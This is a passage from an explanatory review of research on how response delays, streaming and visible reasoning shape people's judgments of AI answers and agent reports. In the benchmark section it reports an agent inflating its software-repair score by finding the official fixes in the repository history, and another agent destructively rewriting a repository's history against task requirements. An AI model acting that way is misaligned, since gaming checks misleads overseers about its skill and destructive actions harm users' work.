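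Buell and Norton asked people how much effort "the website" had made, but how grateful they felt "toward the company". Gratitude makes more sense toward the company, which can choose to build a thorough search and pay to run it. But the display is poor evidence of that choice, since a company can animate a list of sites whether or not it searches them well.

People seem to judge software partly by how hard it appears to work. In two experiments on product recommendation programs, Tsekouras and Li (2015, *The Dual Role of Perceived Effort in Personalized Recommendations*) found that people thought better of a program when they believed it had worked harder. Having to make an effort themselves lowered their opinion, but less so if the program also seemed to be working hard. In an earlier study, Li and Tsekouras (2012, *Reciprocity in effort to personalize*) found that people's own effort counted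 against the program only when they thought they had done more than it had.

Tsekouras and Li explain this with theories of fairness and reciprocity, which would mean people expect software to do its share. But a person who has done most of the work could also reasonably conclude that the program isn't very useful, without feeling unfairly treated. The interaction between the two kinds of effort was weaker among people who were more familiar with the recommendation setting, so the reactions of first-time users may not last.

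## Do people give machines credit for effort, and should they?

People usually give machines less credit for effort than they give humans, and sometimes none. Whether they should give credit depends on whether a machine's good results take more work than its bad ones. The studies of people's reactions cover shopping tools, prediction software, and AI-made images and texts, while the best evidence on whether extra work improves results comes from AI agents.

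### How hard do machines seem to work?

*Do Computers Sweat?* (Bechwati and Xia, 2003) compared electronic shopping aids with human ones in two laboratory experiments. People thought the electronic aids put in less effort than the human ones but saved the shopper just as much effort. The more effort they thought the electronic aid had saved them, the more satisfied they were with the search. So, unlike in the labor illusion, shoppers can be satisfied with a tool that seems to put in little effort, as long as they think it saves them effort.

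The studies of recommendation programs suggested that people still care whether a program does its share of the work. Tsekouras, Li and Benbasat (2021) also found that this matters less to people who know the type of product being recommended, perhaps because they can judge the recommendations directly.

### Slow people and slow algorithms

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people to test whether people interpret a delay differently when it comes from software. In the first two, participants imagined forecasting how well students would do at university or how much of a product a company would sell. They read that a colleague, or an algorithm called StatCast, had made some predictions "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants thought the colleague's slow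 predictions were more accurate than the quick ones and the algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate, though both effects were small.

The third study, with 486 people, also asked about effort and difficulty. These are the average accuracy ratings, out of 7:

| Who made the prediction | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

The result that stands out is the low rating for quick colleagues. People seem to have thought that a colleague who answered at once hadn't tried, but they didn't hold speed against the algorithm. (The effect may be larger here than in the first two studies because the question itself reminded people of the response time.)

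About 81% of the people who judged a colleague said predicting sales is difficult for a human, and 79% of those who judged the algorithm said it is easy for an algorithm. A slow response made both the colleague and the algorithm seem to have tried harder. People who thought the colleague had tried harder also thought the prediction was more accurate, but there was no such link for the algorithm.

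This explains why people didn't reward the algorithm for taking longer, but not why they rated it lower. If its effort is irrelevant to accuracy, people should rate slow and quick predictions the same. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of buggy software. Their sixth study fits that idea. People were more inclined to ignore the algorithm and ask a colleague when it was slow (3.90 out of 7) than when it was quick (3.48). A separate group of 50 who heard nothing about its speed averaged 3.54, so slowness seems to have lowered people's opinion of the algorithm more than speed raised it.

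#### Is it really about difficulty?

To test their explanation, Efendić and colleagues ran two studies of 100 people each and told participants how difficult each prediction was. An easy prediction had nine or ten useful pieces of information behind it, and a difficult one had one or two. People rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones when the task was difficult. When the task was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one study, and speed made no significant difference in the other.

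So difficulty matters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because a delay helped the colleague more than it helped the algorithm even when the difficulty was stated. "Difficult" also meant that information was missing, which calculation can't replace. A task that is hard because it needs a lot of calculation might be a better test of whether people credit a machine for taking longer.

In a supplementary study, people rated slow predictions as more accurate, even from an algorithm, if they believed the algorithm had average expertise. Distrust of slow algorithms is therefore not a general rule.

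#### Repeated use and real money

The fifth and seventh studies used predictions of English football matches from a real forecasting model. In the fifth, 236 people judged twelve predictions that either all came quickly or all came slowly. People rated the slow predictions 0.44 points lower than the fast ones at the first match and 0.78 points lower at the twelfth. The gap might have grown because people became irritated, or because they needed several examples to decide what was slow. In the earlier studies, the speed of the first prediction people saw affected their opinion of a colleague but not of the algorithm.

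In the seventh study, 200 people could choose three predictions and earn 5 pence for each that came true. The algorithm had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds over some and 11 to 13 seconds over others. People chose quick predictions 63.5% of the time, although the times were random and so couldn't help them win. Americans, who knew less about the league, favored quick predictions more than Britons did (67.6% against 59.3%). As with the recommendation programs, people who knew less about the subject seem to have relied more on an irrelevant cue. These results call for some caution because 149 of the 349 people who started the study either didn't finish or failed an attention check.

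A ten-second delay from a forecasting formula is also very different from an agent spending 40 minutes on a bus report. People may expect the report to take time, and if they do, an instant report could look more suspicious than a slow one.

### When a delay helps people judge

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), people made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. When the advice came more slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

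The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Efendić and colleagues mostly asked how accurate a prediction seemed, and people knew little about it besides its source and speed. In the visual task, people could look at the picture and make their own estimate while they waited. Park and colleagues also varied how good the algorithm was, so they could see whether people trusted the good ones. A delay that made every algorithm look better would have increased reliance on the bad ones too.

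Interviews with the in-person participants suggest that people used the wait to think about the task and to compare how they had reached their estimate with how the algorithm might have reached its own. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes the wait as an opportunity for deliberate thinking. On this account, the delay helped because people used it to think, not because they believed the algorithm was working.

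This benefit probably doesn't carry over to a long report. The councillor can't form an independent estimate of the cost of electric buses while waiting, and is more likely to do something else. A pause might help more after the report arrives, when there are figures to check.

### Work labelled as AI-made

Labeling work as AI-made can be an effort cue, because people assume the work was easy. Researchers tested whether this lowers ratings of creativity in four experiments with just over 2,000 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They showed everyone the same kind of work but varied whether they attributed it to a human or an AI.

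Hong Kong students rated Australian Aboriginal paintings lower when they believed an AI had made them (an average of 3.43 out of 5) than when they believed an artist had (3.65). But American participants rated advertising posters almost equally whether the posters were labeled as the work of an AI (3.83) or a human designer (3.86). Ideas for new businesses also got almost equal ratings under both labels.

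People thought that the AI had made less effort on the posters and business ideas, and those who perceived more effort gave higher creativity ratings. The researchers concluded from a mediation analysis that lower perceived effort reduces ratings of AI work. By their estimate, this should have lowered the ratings of AI-labelled posters by about 0.3 points, ten times the actual difference of 0.03. Either something else about the AI label offset most of that reduction, or perceived effort had less influence than they estimated, perhaps because people who like a poster assume that someone worked hard on it.

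The fourth experiment is better evidence because the researchers also varied how long each painting had supposedly taken. With 808 participants, a longer time raised the creativity rating by 0.11 points for paintings labelled as human and 0.10 for those labelled as AI. People therefore gave the machine about as much credit for effort as they gave the artist. But the effect was small, and the label itself made a difference of 0.43 points. People rated an AI painting that had taken a long time as less creative than a human painting that had taken a short time.

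These experiments also allow an estimate of how much of the 0.43 comes from effort. The longer times raised perceived effort by 0.66 points and creativity by 0.10, or about 0.15 points of creativity for each point of effort. In the poster experiment, people thought the AI had put in 1.2 points less effort than the human. If the same was true of the paintings, effort would explain about 0.18 of the 0.43, which is less than half. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments that used different questions.

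Consumer research also finds that effort is one cause among several. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, attribute part of the difference in how people see AI-made and human-made products to beliefs about effort and creativity. Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithm Discount*, interviewed 41 people about digital news, then had 421 people choose between news offerings that differed in several ways at once. People valued algorithm-made news less, by an amount that depended on their beliefs about the love and effort in it, the type of article, and their curiosity about algorithm-made products. Curiosity might be one reason the ratings of AI-labelled posters did not fall.

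Showing how an AI made something might also help, but the evidence is weak. *Struggle Premium* concludes from a survey of 70 people, most of them students, that effort cues improved people's views of AI-generated work. The survey had no comparison group that saw the same works without the cues. It also asked people to choose between human work with visible effort and AI work without any visible process, so their answers could reflect a preference for visible effort, for human authorship, or both. The paper also treats an average of 1.73, on a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI", as little preference for human work, but if "definitely human" was scored as 1, that average shows a strong preference for it.

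### When is effort evidence of quality?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show when people should give credit for effort:

odds that the work is good, given the cue = odds beforehand × (how often good work has the cue / how often bad work has it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the cue is a reason to think better of the work, and if it is below 1, a reason to think worse of it. If it is exactly 1, the cue is no reason to do either.

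Suppose, using invented numbers, that the town hires a human analyst and half of the analyst's reports are good. If the analyst spent a long time only on good reports, a long time would prove that a report was good. More realistically, the analyst spends a long time on 80% of the good reports and 20% of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so learning that a report took a long time raises the odds that it is good from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an 80% chance.

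The analyst's hours are informative because someone who doesn't care about a report won't usually give up a weekend for it. An agent's display is less informative because adding another line to a list of searches, or leaving a progress bar on the screen for longer, takes almost no effort, whether the report is good or bad.

Suppose an agent's reports start out with the same pattern as the analyst's. The company that sells the agent then pads some share, s, of the runs that would have looked short, without checking whether the reports are good. The likelihood ratio becomes:

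(0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s)

| Share of short runs padded | Good reports that look long | Bad reports that look long | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a long-looking report is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| A quarter | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Half | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The reports and the look of a long run haven't changed. But a councillor who learned from human analysts to be 80% confident in a report that looks like the result of a long run is now 20 percentage points too confident if the company pads half of the short runs, and 30 points too confident if it pads them all.

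If the company tests several versions of the display and keeps the one users rate highest, it could end up with the busiest display without anyone having decided to mislead people.

The ratio can also fall below 1, for example if an agent stops when it finds a good answer and keeps working without progress when it can't. If 40% of its good reports and 70% of its bad ones took a long time, then learning that a report took a long time would lower the chance that it is good from 50% to 36%.

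By this standard, the people who gave StatCast no credit for slowness were probably right. A fixed formula does much the same calculation for every student or football match, so a delay is more likely to come from a busy computer than from extra analysis. Marking StatCast down for slowness is harder to justify, unless slow software is more often faulty.

### Do AI agents do better when they work harder?

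An agent can do a different amount of work each time, so its effort could be informative in a way that a fixed formula's isn't. Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation they use on a request. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) varied this setting on eight models while keeping the tasks the same. Two of its four benchmarks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, needed a single response. The other two, tasks in a computer terminal and repairs to real software, tested agents working over many steps.

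On the mathematics problems, seven of the eight models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest setting with reasoning on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna went from 75.7% correct to 96.7%. The software repairs gave more mixed results:

| Model | Solved at lowest setting | Solved at highest setting | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 25.0% | 54.5% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54.5% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
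| Kimi K3 | 54.5% | 70.5% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 50.0% | 61.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 47.7% | 56.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.1% | 59.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.8% | 50.0% | 0.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.5% | 43.2% | 0.8 |

The last column is this report's calculation from Sun and colleagues' percentages. It shows how much evidence the highest setting provides that a repair succeeded, if a rater sees equal numbers of runs at both settings. Most of the ratios are above 1, but all are well below the 4 in the invented example of the human analyst. There were only 44 repairs, so luck could explain most of the differences, though probably not Inkling's.

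These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, agents could find the official repair in the software's history, and GPT-5.6-sol looked at it on 15.9% of tasks at the low setting and 75.0% at the highest. At the highest setting, its success rate was 77.3% in the original and 59.1% in the corrected version. Some of the extra effort had gone into finding the official repair, which helps a user who only wants working software but makes the score a misleading measure of skill.

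#### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can score higher overall with more effort and still fail tasks that it solved with less. On the terminal benchmark, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort setting that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from its second-highest setting to its highest, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

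This doesn't show that extra effort made those tasks harder, because each agent tried each task only once per setting and some results would have changed anyway. An agent with a 70% chance of solving a task at either setting has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of succeeding at the lower setting and failing at the higher one. Sun and colleagues examined another benchmark with four runs per task and again found losses, at rates comparable to chance. Still, a user who pays for more effort gets one run, and that run can fail where a cheaper one would have succeeded.

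Some longer runs also went wrong in identifiable ways. When asked to clean up a software repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting but failed at its highest. At the highest setting, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed something the task required it to keep.

#### What users can see

Users often see the number of steps or the running time but not the reasoning setting, and step counts and running times can be poor guides to how much reasoning took place. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at the low setting. In contrast, GPT-5.6-sol's calls rose from 14.7 at its low setting to 28.4 at its highest, on software repairs it could solve at either setting.

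Long runs may also be more common on hard tasks, which are the most likely to fail. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which coding agents' failed attempts cost more than their successful ones. More effort could therefore help on any given task even if the longest runs are the least successful across all tasks.

Signs of checking look somewhat more useful. On the terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On those it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The model checked more on the tasks it passed, although more checking didn't guarantee success. These results cover only one model on at most 30 tasks, and some tasks may just be easier to check.

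Machine effort is therefore a signal of quality, though an imperfect one. The councillor has some reason to expect a better report from a higher setting, especially if the model has done better at that setting on similar work, but much less reason to expect one because it "took 40 minutes". Relying on the setting still requires some trust in the company. Sun and colleagues point out that users can't see how much reasoning they are getting or whether it made a difference, and they want providers to make the charges for it verifiable.

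## Does it matter whether an AI answer appears at once, slowly or word by word?

People rate an AI answer differently depending on how it reaches the screen. On a French chatbot arena, answers that appeared at once won votes about half as often as the same answers shown gradually. Slowing down a gradual answer had no detectable benefit, and a longer pause before the first word produced only small gains in an online experiment. This evidence comes from chatbots and writing tools, not from AI agents.

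Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model produces it. Streaming could look like work in progress, but it also gives the user something to read, whereas people on the travel sites watched an animation of the search before they got their flights.

### A pause before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults did three short tasks with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some wrote new material, such as a slogan, and others gave advice, such as how to improve a reply to a friend. The first word of each answer came after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the person's group, and the rest streamed at the same pace for everyone. During the wait, people saw only a pulsing cursor, with no "thinking" label or list of steps.

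People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers as less useful (6.19) than the 9-second group did (6.44). These differences are about 0.3 standard deviations. The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from those of either other group.

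The pause made a statistically significant difference to only two of the seven questions that Tan and colleagues asked about the answers. Because testing seven questions raises the chance of a false positive, a cautious analyst would look for a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the pause had no effect) below about 0.007 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value for thoughtfulness is right at that limit, and the one for usefulness, 0.028, is above it.

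Trust in the chatbot's information didn't change significantly with the delay. But with about 80 people at each delay, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the one on thoughtfulness. *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, a summary from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where Tan works, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. That worry is reasonable, but the answers to the experiment's question about trust don't support it.

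Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and commented on it, 43 (about 31%, or 18% of all participants) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, though the question had mentioned thoughtfulness as an example. More people (63) said the delay made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Five people, all in the 9-second group, said they used the wait productively, for instance to plan their next request, so better requests might explain a little of the gain in usefulness.

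The thoughtfulness result seems to conflict with the distrust of slow algorithms in forecasting. Perhaps people think giving advice is harder for a machine than predicting sales, so they are more willing to believe that advice takes time.

Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing assistants and similar tools might deliberately slow answers down, but think users should then know about the delay or be able to control it. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

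### An accidental lottery

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a much larger effect on compar:IA, a public arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. Like Search Arena, it shows two anonymous answers side by side and collects votes. The arena's designers had thought faster answers might have an advantage.

In March 2026 the developers began storing the models' first answers to save money. From then on, if a visitor opened with a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the server randomly either requested a fresh answer, which the visitor watched stream in, or replayed a stored one.

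The developers wanted a replay to look like any other answer, so their code released the stored text in about fifteen pieces with a short pause after each. But a flaw in the server ended the pause whenever the other answer produced some text. As a result, the median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer to the same prompts. The flaw accidentally created a randomized comparison between answers that streamed and answers that appeared at once.

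#### How random was it?

The draw between replays and fresh answers didn't depend on who was asking, so for the same model and prompt, both should have gone to similar people. Chen and colleagues checked this and found almost no difference in the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or the side of the screen where the answer appeared. They also compared answers within the same week, because the share of replays jumped from 42% to 74% in April.

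The assignment of replays wasn't perfectly random. The public data show which answers were replays but not which answers the server could have replayed. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct that from the logs, and they found no earlier answer for 6% of the replays. Replays were also 1.3% longer in characters than fresh answers, but this shouldn't have hurt them because voters tend to prefer longer answers.

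#### What happened to the replayed answers

When visitors voted between a replay and a fresh answer and didn't call a tie, they chose the replay 22% of the time. After adjusting for the models, the prompt and the week, Chen and colleagues estimate that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

That would lower an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 24%, a drop of about 1.1 in its Bradley-Terry score. The drop is roughly four times the advantage associated with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations on Search Arena. If a tie counts as half a win, the replay penalty is 15.9 points.

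Nearly all replays repeated an earlier answer word for word, so Chen and colleagues could also compare votes on the same text in both forms. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won, on average, 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. The replays came later, but typically by less than an hour, and leaving out prompts whose answers depend on the date barely changed the main estimate.

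Visitors could attach labels to their votes. This table shows how much more or less often they applied four of those labels to replays than to fresh answers, in percentage points:

| Label | Same model and prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Only the −6.3 is small enough to be plausibly due to chance. A text doesn't become less complete because it arrives faster, so some voters must have misjudged the text, or at least used the labels carelessly. Chen and colleagues point out that the labels show how people justified a vote, which may not be what they believed. Someone who has already decided against an answer might call it "superficial" because they can't think of a better reason.

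The penalty for an instant answer was larger when the other answer streamed in, but it remained when both were instant. Visitors could also give a thumbs-up to a single answer, and did so 5.6% of the time when both answers were fresh. For a replay, which appeared instantly, the rate was 3.0 points lower if the other answer was fresh and 1.4 points lower if it was also a replay.

The main estimate is based on only 1,005 decisive votes. The questions were also unusual, because the server could replay an answer only if someone had recently typed the same prompt. Most of these prompts were short, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common account for 62% of the answers in the lottery. Many visitors come from schools and universities, and a student with an assigned prompt may vote after a glance, while a councillor deciding about buses would probably read more carefully.

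However, short prompts can get long answers, and more than half of the decisive votes were on pairs that averaged over 1,500 characters per answer. The estimated penalty was 48.1 points for those pairs and 19.1 for pairs that averaged under 300. This is weak evidence that the penalty grows with length, because a direct test showed no clear trend. The separate estimates for short, medium and long answers also average well above the overall 25.8, which suggests they are sensitive to how the analysis weights the votes.

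### Waiting for an answer that streams

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of waiting in 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers streamed. Hard questions and long answers take longer, so a direct comparison of quick and slow answers wouldn't show what waiting does. But on some days a company's servers were busy and its model answered everyone slowly, whatever they had asked. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how slow a model was for other visitors on the same day, which let them estimate the effect of a delay that had little to do with the question.

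Slower answers didn't win more often. The estimated effect of doubling an answer's time ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so any credit for the extra time must be small. This method assumes that congestion affected visitors only through the wait, which isn't quite true because models also produced slightly less reasoning text on busy days.

The result is compatible with the experiment by Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have begun, so a model that is slow to start delays both answers equally. The votes therefore would not show whether visitors think better of answers that follow a longer initial pause.

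Longer waits did make visitors less likely to continue. They asked a second question in 23.1% of these conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the longest waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Between median waits of 10 and 40 seconds, the rate hardly changed.

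Chen and colleagues found a similar downside to slower replies in about 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing them. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. When congestion made the wait roughly 2.7 times as long, that share fell by an estimated 1.8 percentage points.

The WildChat estimate is less solid than its sample size suggests. It comes mainly from later replies in a conversation and from the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the congestion estimate was a rise of 1.3 points with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so it shows no clear effect in either direction.

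It is also hard to say how much users lost by stopping, because some may have given up on a useful conversation while others may have already had what they needed. Tan and colleagues found that longer pauses didn't change how many prompts people sent, but their participants had tasks to finish.

These results make it harder to justify slowing an answer down just to make it seem more thoughtful, and Chen and colleagues advise against it. They also point out that a vote between two answers can't measure the effect of a delay that applies to both, so an arena's results could fail to show the harm at all.

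### The pace of the words

The replays on compar:IA were too fast to follow, which raises the question of whether there is a best pace. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine that they were writing fiction or material for a tourist agency. An AI tool then continued a prepared text in one of five ways. Zhou and colleagues paired the texts with the displays at random and asked people to rate the result from −2 to 2:

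| How the text appeared | Words per minute | Quality | Comfort of reading | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 600 | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| Letters in random order | 600 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.39 |

The medium pace, which is somewhat faster than most people read, got the highest ratings for quality and comfort. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the display wouldn't affect quality ratings. Trust did not differ significantly among the three displays that ran in the normal order.

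Display speed had a small effect on quality ratings. The medium display scored 0.14 points higher than the fast one, which is the closest to an instant answer. If you picked one rating from each at random, the medium one would be higher about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. On compar:IA, fresh answers beat replays 78% of the time.

The gap may be larger on compar:IA because people saw the two answers side by side, which makes any difference in delivery obvious. It may also be larger because Zhou and colleagues told people to finish reading before rating, while visitors to an arena can vote without reading either answer properly.

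According to Chen and colleagues, Jin and Gong's *"Word-by-Word" or "Line-by-Line" Presentation?* (2026) found that people accept AI answers more readily when they appear word by word than line by line, because people feel more immersed. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content, so the result may apply less to the bus report, which the councillor has to understand in order to use.

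### Inferred effort or easier reading?

There are two main explanations for why people prefer streamed answers. One is that they take the unfolding text as a sign of effort and think better of the answer. The other is that text is easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace, whereas people are more likely to skim a block that appears all at once.

If people are inferring effort from the display, the streamed answer's higher rating is inflated. But if streaming helps them take in what the answer says, that rating may be more accurate, and the instant answer may have lost because voters overlooked parts of it.

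This matters for agents too, because an agent's report often arrives all at once at the end of a long run. If people care about effort, 40 minutes of visible searching might protect the report from the penalty the replays received. If the problem is reading, the searching wouldn't help, and the councillor might still skim a long report that appears all at once.

The best evidence that people infer effort from a delay comes from Tan and colleagues, who varied the pause before the first word. The text then streamed at the same pace in every group, so easier reading can't explain why people found the answers more thoughtful after a 9-second pause than after a 2-second one. Some participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also inferred effort from a slow display. One said it "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so leads people to assume that the response is accurate.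 Others said the faster versions lacked depth, although the texts were no shallower.

The ratings in that study fit easier reading better. The medium, backwards and random displays all ran at 600 words per minute, so a text took just as long to appear in each of them, yet people gave much lower quality ratings to the two that were hard to read. The slow display took nearly four times as long as the medium one and got a slightly lower quality rating. If people had mainly been judging by time, it should have done best. (The backwards and random displays may also have looked broken. One participant said they seemed to be "erroring".)

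Chen and colleagues argue that both explanations fit the finding that people gave slower streaming no credit, because a longer wait doesn't show more work if the text is the same. This reasoning matches the results from the travel sites but fits the effort heuristic less well. People who preferred a painting because it had taken 26 hours might be expected to give a slower answer some credit.

The labels on the votes are ambiguous. A reader might call a text "superficial" because it seems to have taken no effort, or because they have only skimmed it.

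Visitors may also have suspected that an instant answer was canned. Replays made up less than a tenth of first answers on compar:IA in this period, so one could easily have looked like a stock response or a fault. Visitors who thought the answer was canned would have been right, but that was no reason to call it incorrect. If they did suspect this, the penalty might fade as people get used to instant answers.

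On the present evidence, inferred effort probably explains the small gain from a pause before the first word, and easier reading probably explains much of the difference between paces. The large penalty on compar:IA could come from either or both.

#### An experiment to separate them

Chen and colleagues propose showing everyone the same answer over the same length of time. For some readers it would unfold at a readable pace, and for others most of it would arrive in a final burst. The experimenters would tell half of each group that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If this weakened the preference for the unfolding answer without making it less comfortable to read, that would point to inferred effort, whereas a preference that survived would point to reading comfort.

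The second outcome would be harder to interpret than the first. Like the fudge tasters, readers might accept that the cue means nothing and still be swayed by it, so a preference that persisted after the warning could still come from inferred effort. A short memory test on the answer would help, since easier reading should also let people remember more of it.

Chen and colleagues would also ask readers, before any overall rating, how likely a particular claim in the answer is to be correct. The experimenters would already know whether the claim is accurate. The responses would show whether the display changes what people believe or only what they say when they explain a vote. This would be especially useful for cases like the bus report, where a councillor may do little harm by finding the report more thoughtful than it is, but could waste a lot of money by believing a wrong cost figure.

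## Does visible reasoning help people judge an AI answer, or only persuade them?

Visible reasoning probably does both. In the most informative experiment so far, people who saw a model's full reasoning trace accepted more of its correct answers than people who didn't, and about as many of its wrong ones. Other studies found that people miss many flaws in an AI's reasoning, and that showing the reasoning can make a system more appealing without making its users more accurate. These studies cover chatbots and other language models, not AI agents, and researchers can't yet separate the effect of the effort a trace displays from the effect of its arguments.

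### Eight exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very hard entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. Most participants couldn't solve the problems. They knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to check the answer. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

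Everyone saw the question and the AI's answer. The five groups, of about 25 people each, differed in what else they saw:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias toward "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
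| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages using signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of being right. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. The judge accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the gap between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Bias measures how low the judge's threshold is.

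sensitivity = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

bias = [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. With the answer alone, the two positions are 0.26 and 0.11, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.16 and a bias of about 0.18. With the full trace, they are 0.67 and 0.10, which gives a sensitivity of 0.57 and a bias of 0.39.

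A sensitivity of 0 means people are guessing. If they had to pick the correct answer from a pair, they would succeed about 54% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.16 and about 66% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.57.

On this analysis, the trace helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but also made them readier to say "correct". If their sensitivity had risen to 0.57 with no change in bias, they would have accepted only about 46% of the wrong answers, but they still accepted 54%. The same numbers could also arise if the trace made correct answers look better without affecting how wrong ones looked. In that case, people need not have become readier to say "correct". Two percentages aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

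#### What the figures support

In the table, traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 14.6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 0.2. These results don't fit the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept more of an AI's answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the results for one-sided explanations somewhat better, since those raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8.

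In the study by Palod and colleagues, 41.9% of the answers people accepted were wrong when they saw a trace, compared with 47.3% when they saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues nevertheless write that traces increased this share, which they call "false trust". The trace also did at least as well on sensitivity as the two-sided arguments, which they call the only format that really helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

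The samples are too small to support firm conclusions, since each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments. Even if all the judgments were independent, the trace's gain in sensitivity would be 0.42 with a margin of error of about 0.5, so the true gain could be zero. Acceptance of wrong answers could have risen or fallen by as much as 14 points. The judgments weren't independent, because each person made eight of them and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The experiment therefore neither supports the abstract's claim about traces nor rules it out.

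With the two-sided arguments, people had nearly the same sensitivity as with the trace and almost the same bias as with the answer alone. This is promising because we would hope for roughly this result from a trace that informed people without persuading them.

Whether persuasion does harm also depends on how often the AI is right, which Palod and colleagues fixed at half. Suppose it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would then have judged about 72% of answers correctly with a trace, 66% with arguments on both sides and 59% with the answer alone. A readiness to say "correct" is costly with an unreliable system but mostly useful with a reliable one. (The same share of wrong answers would still get through.)

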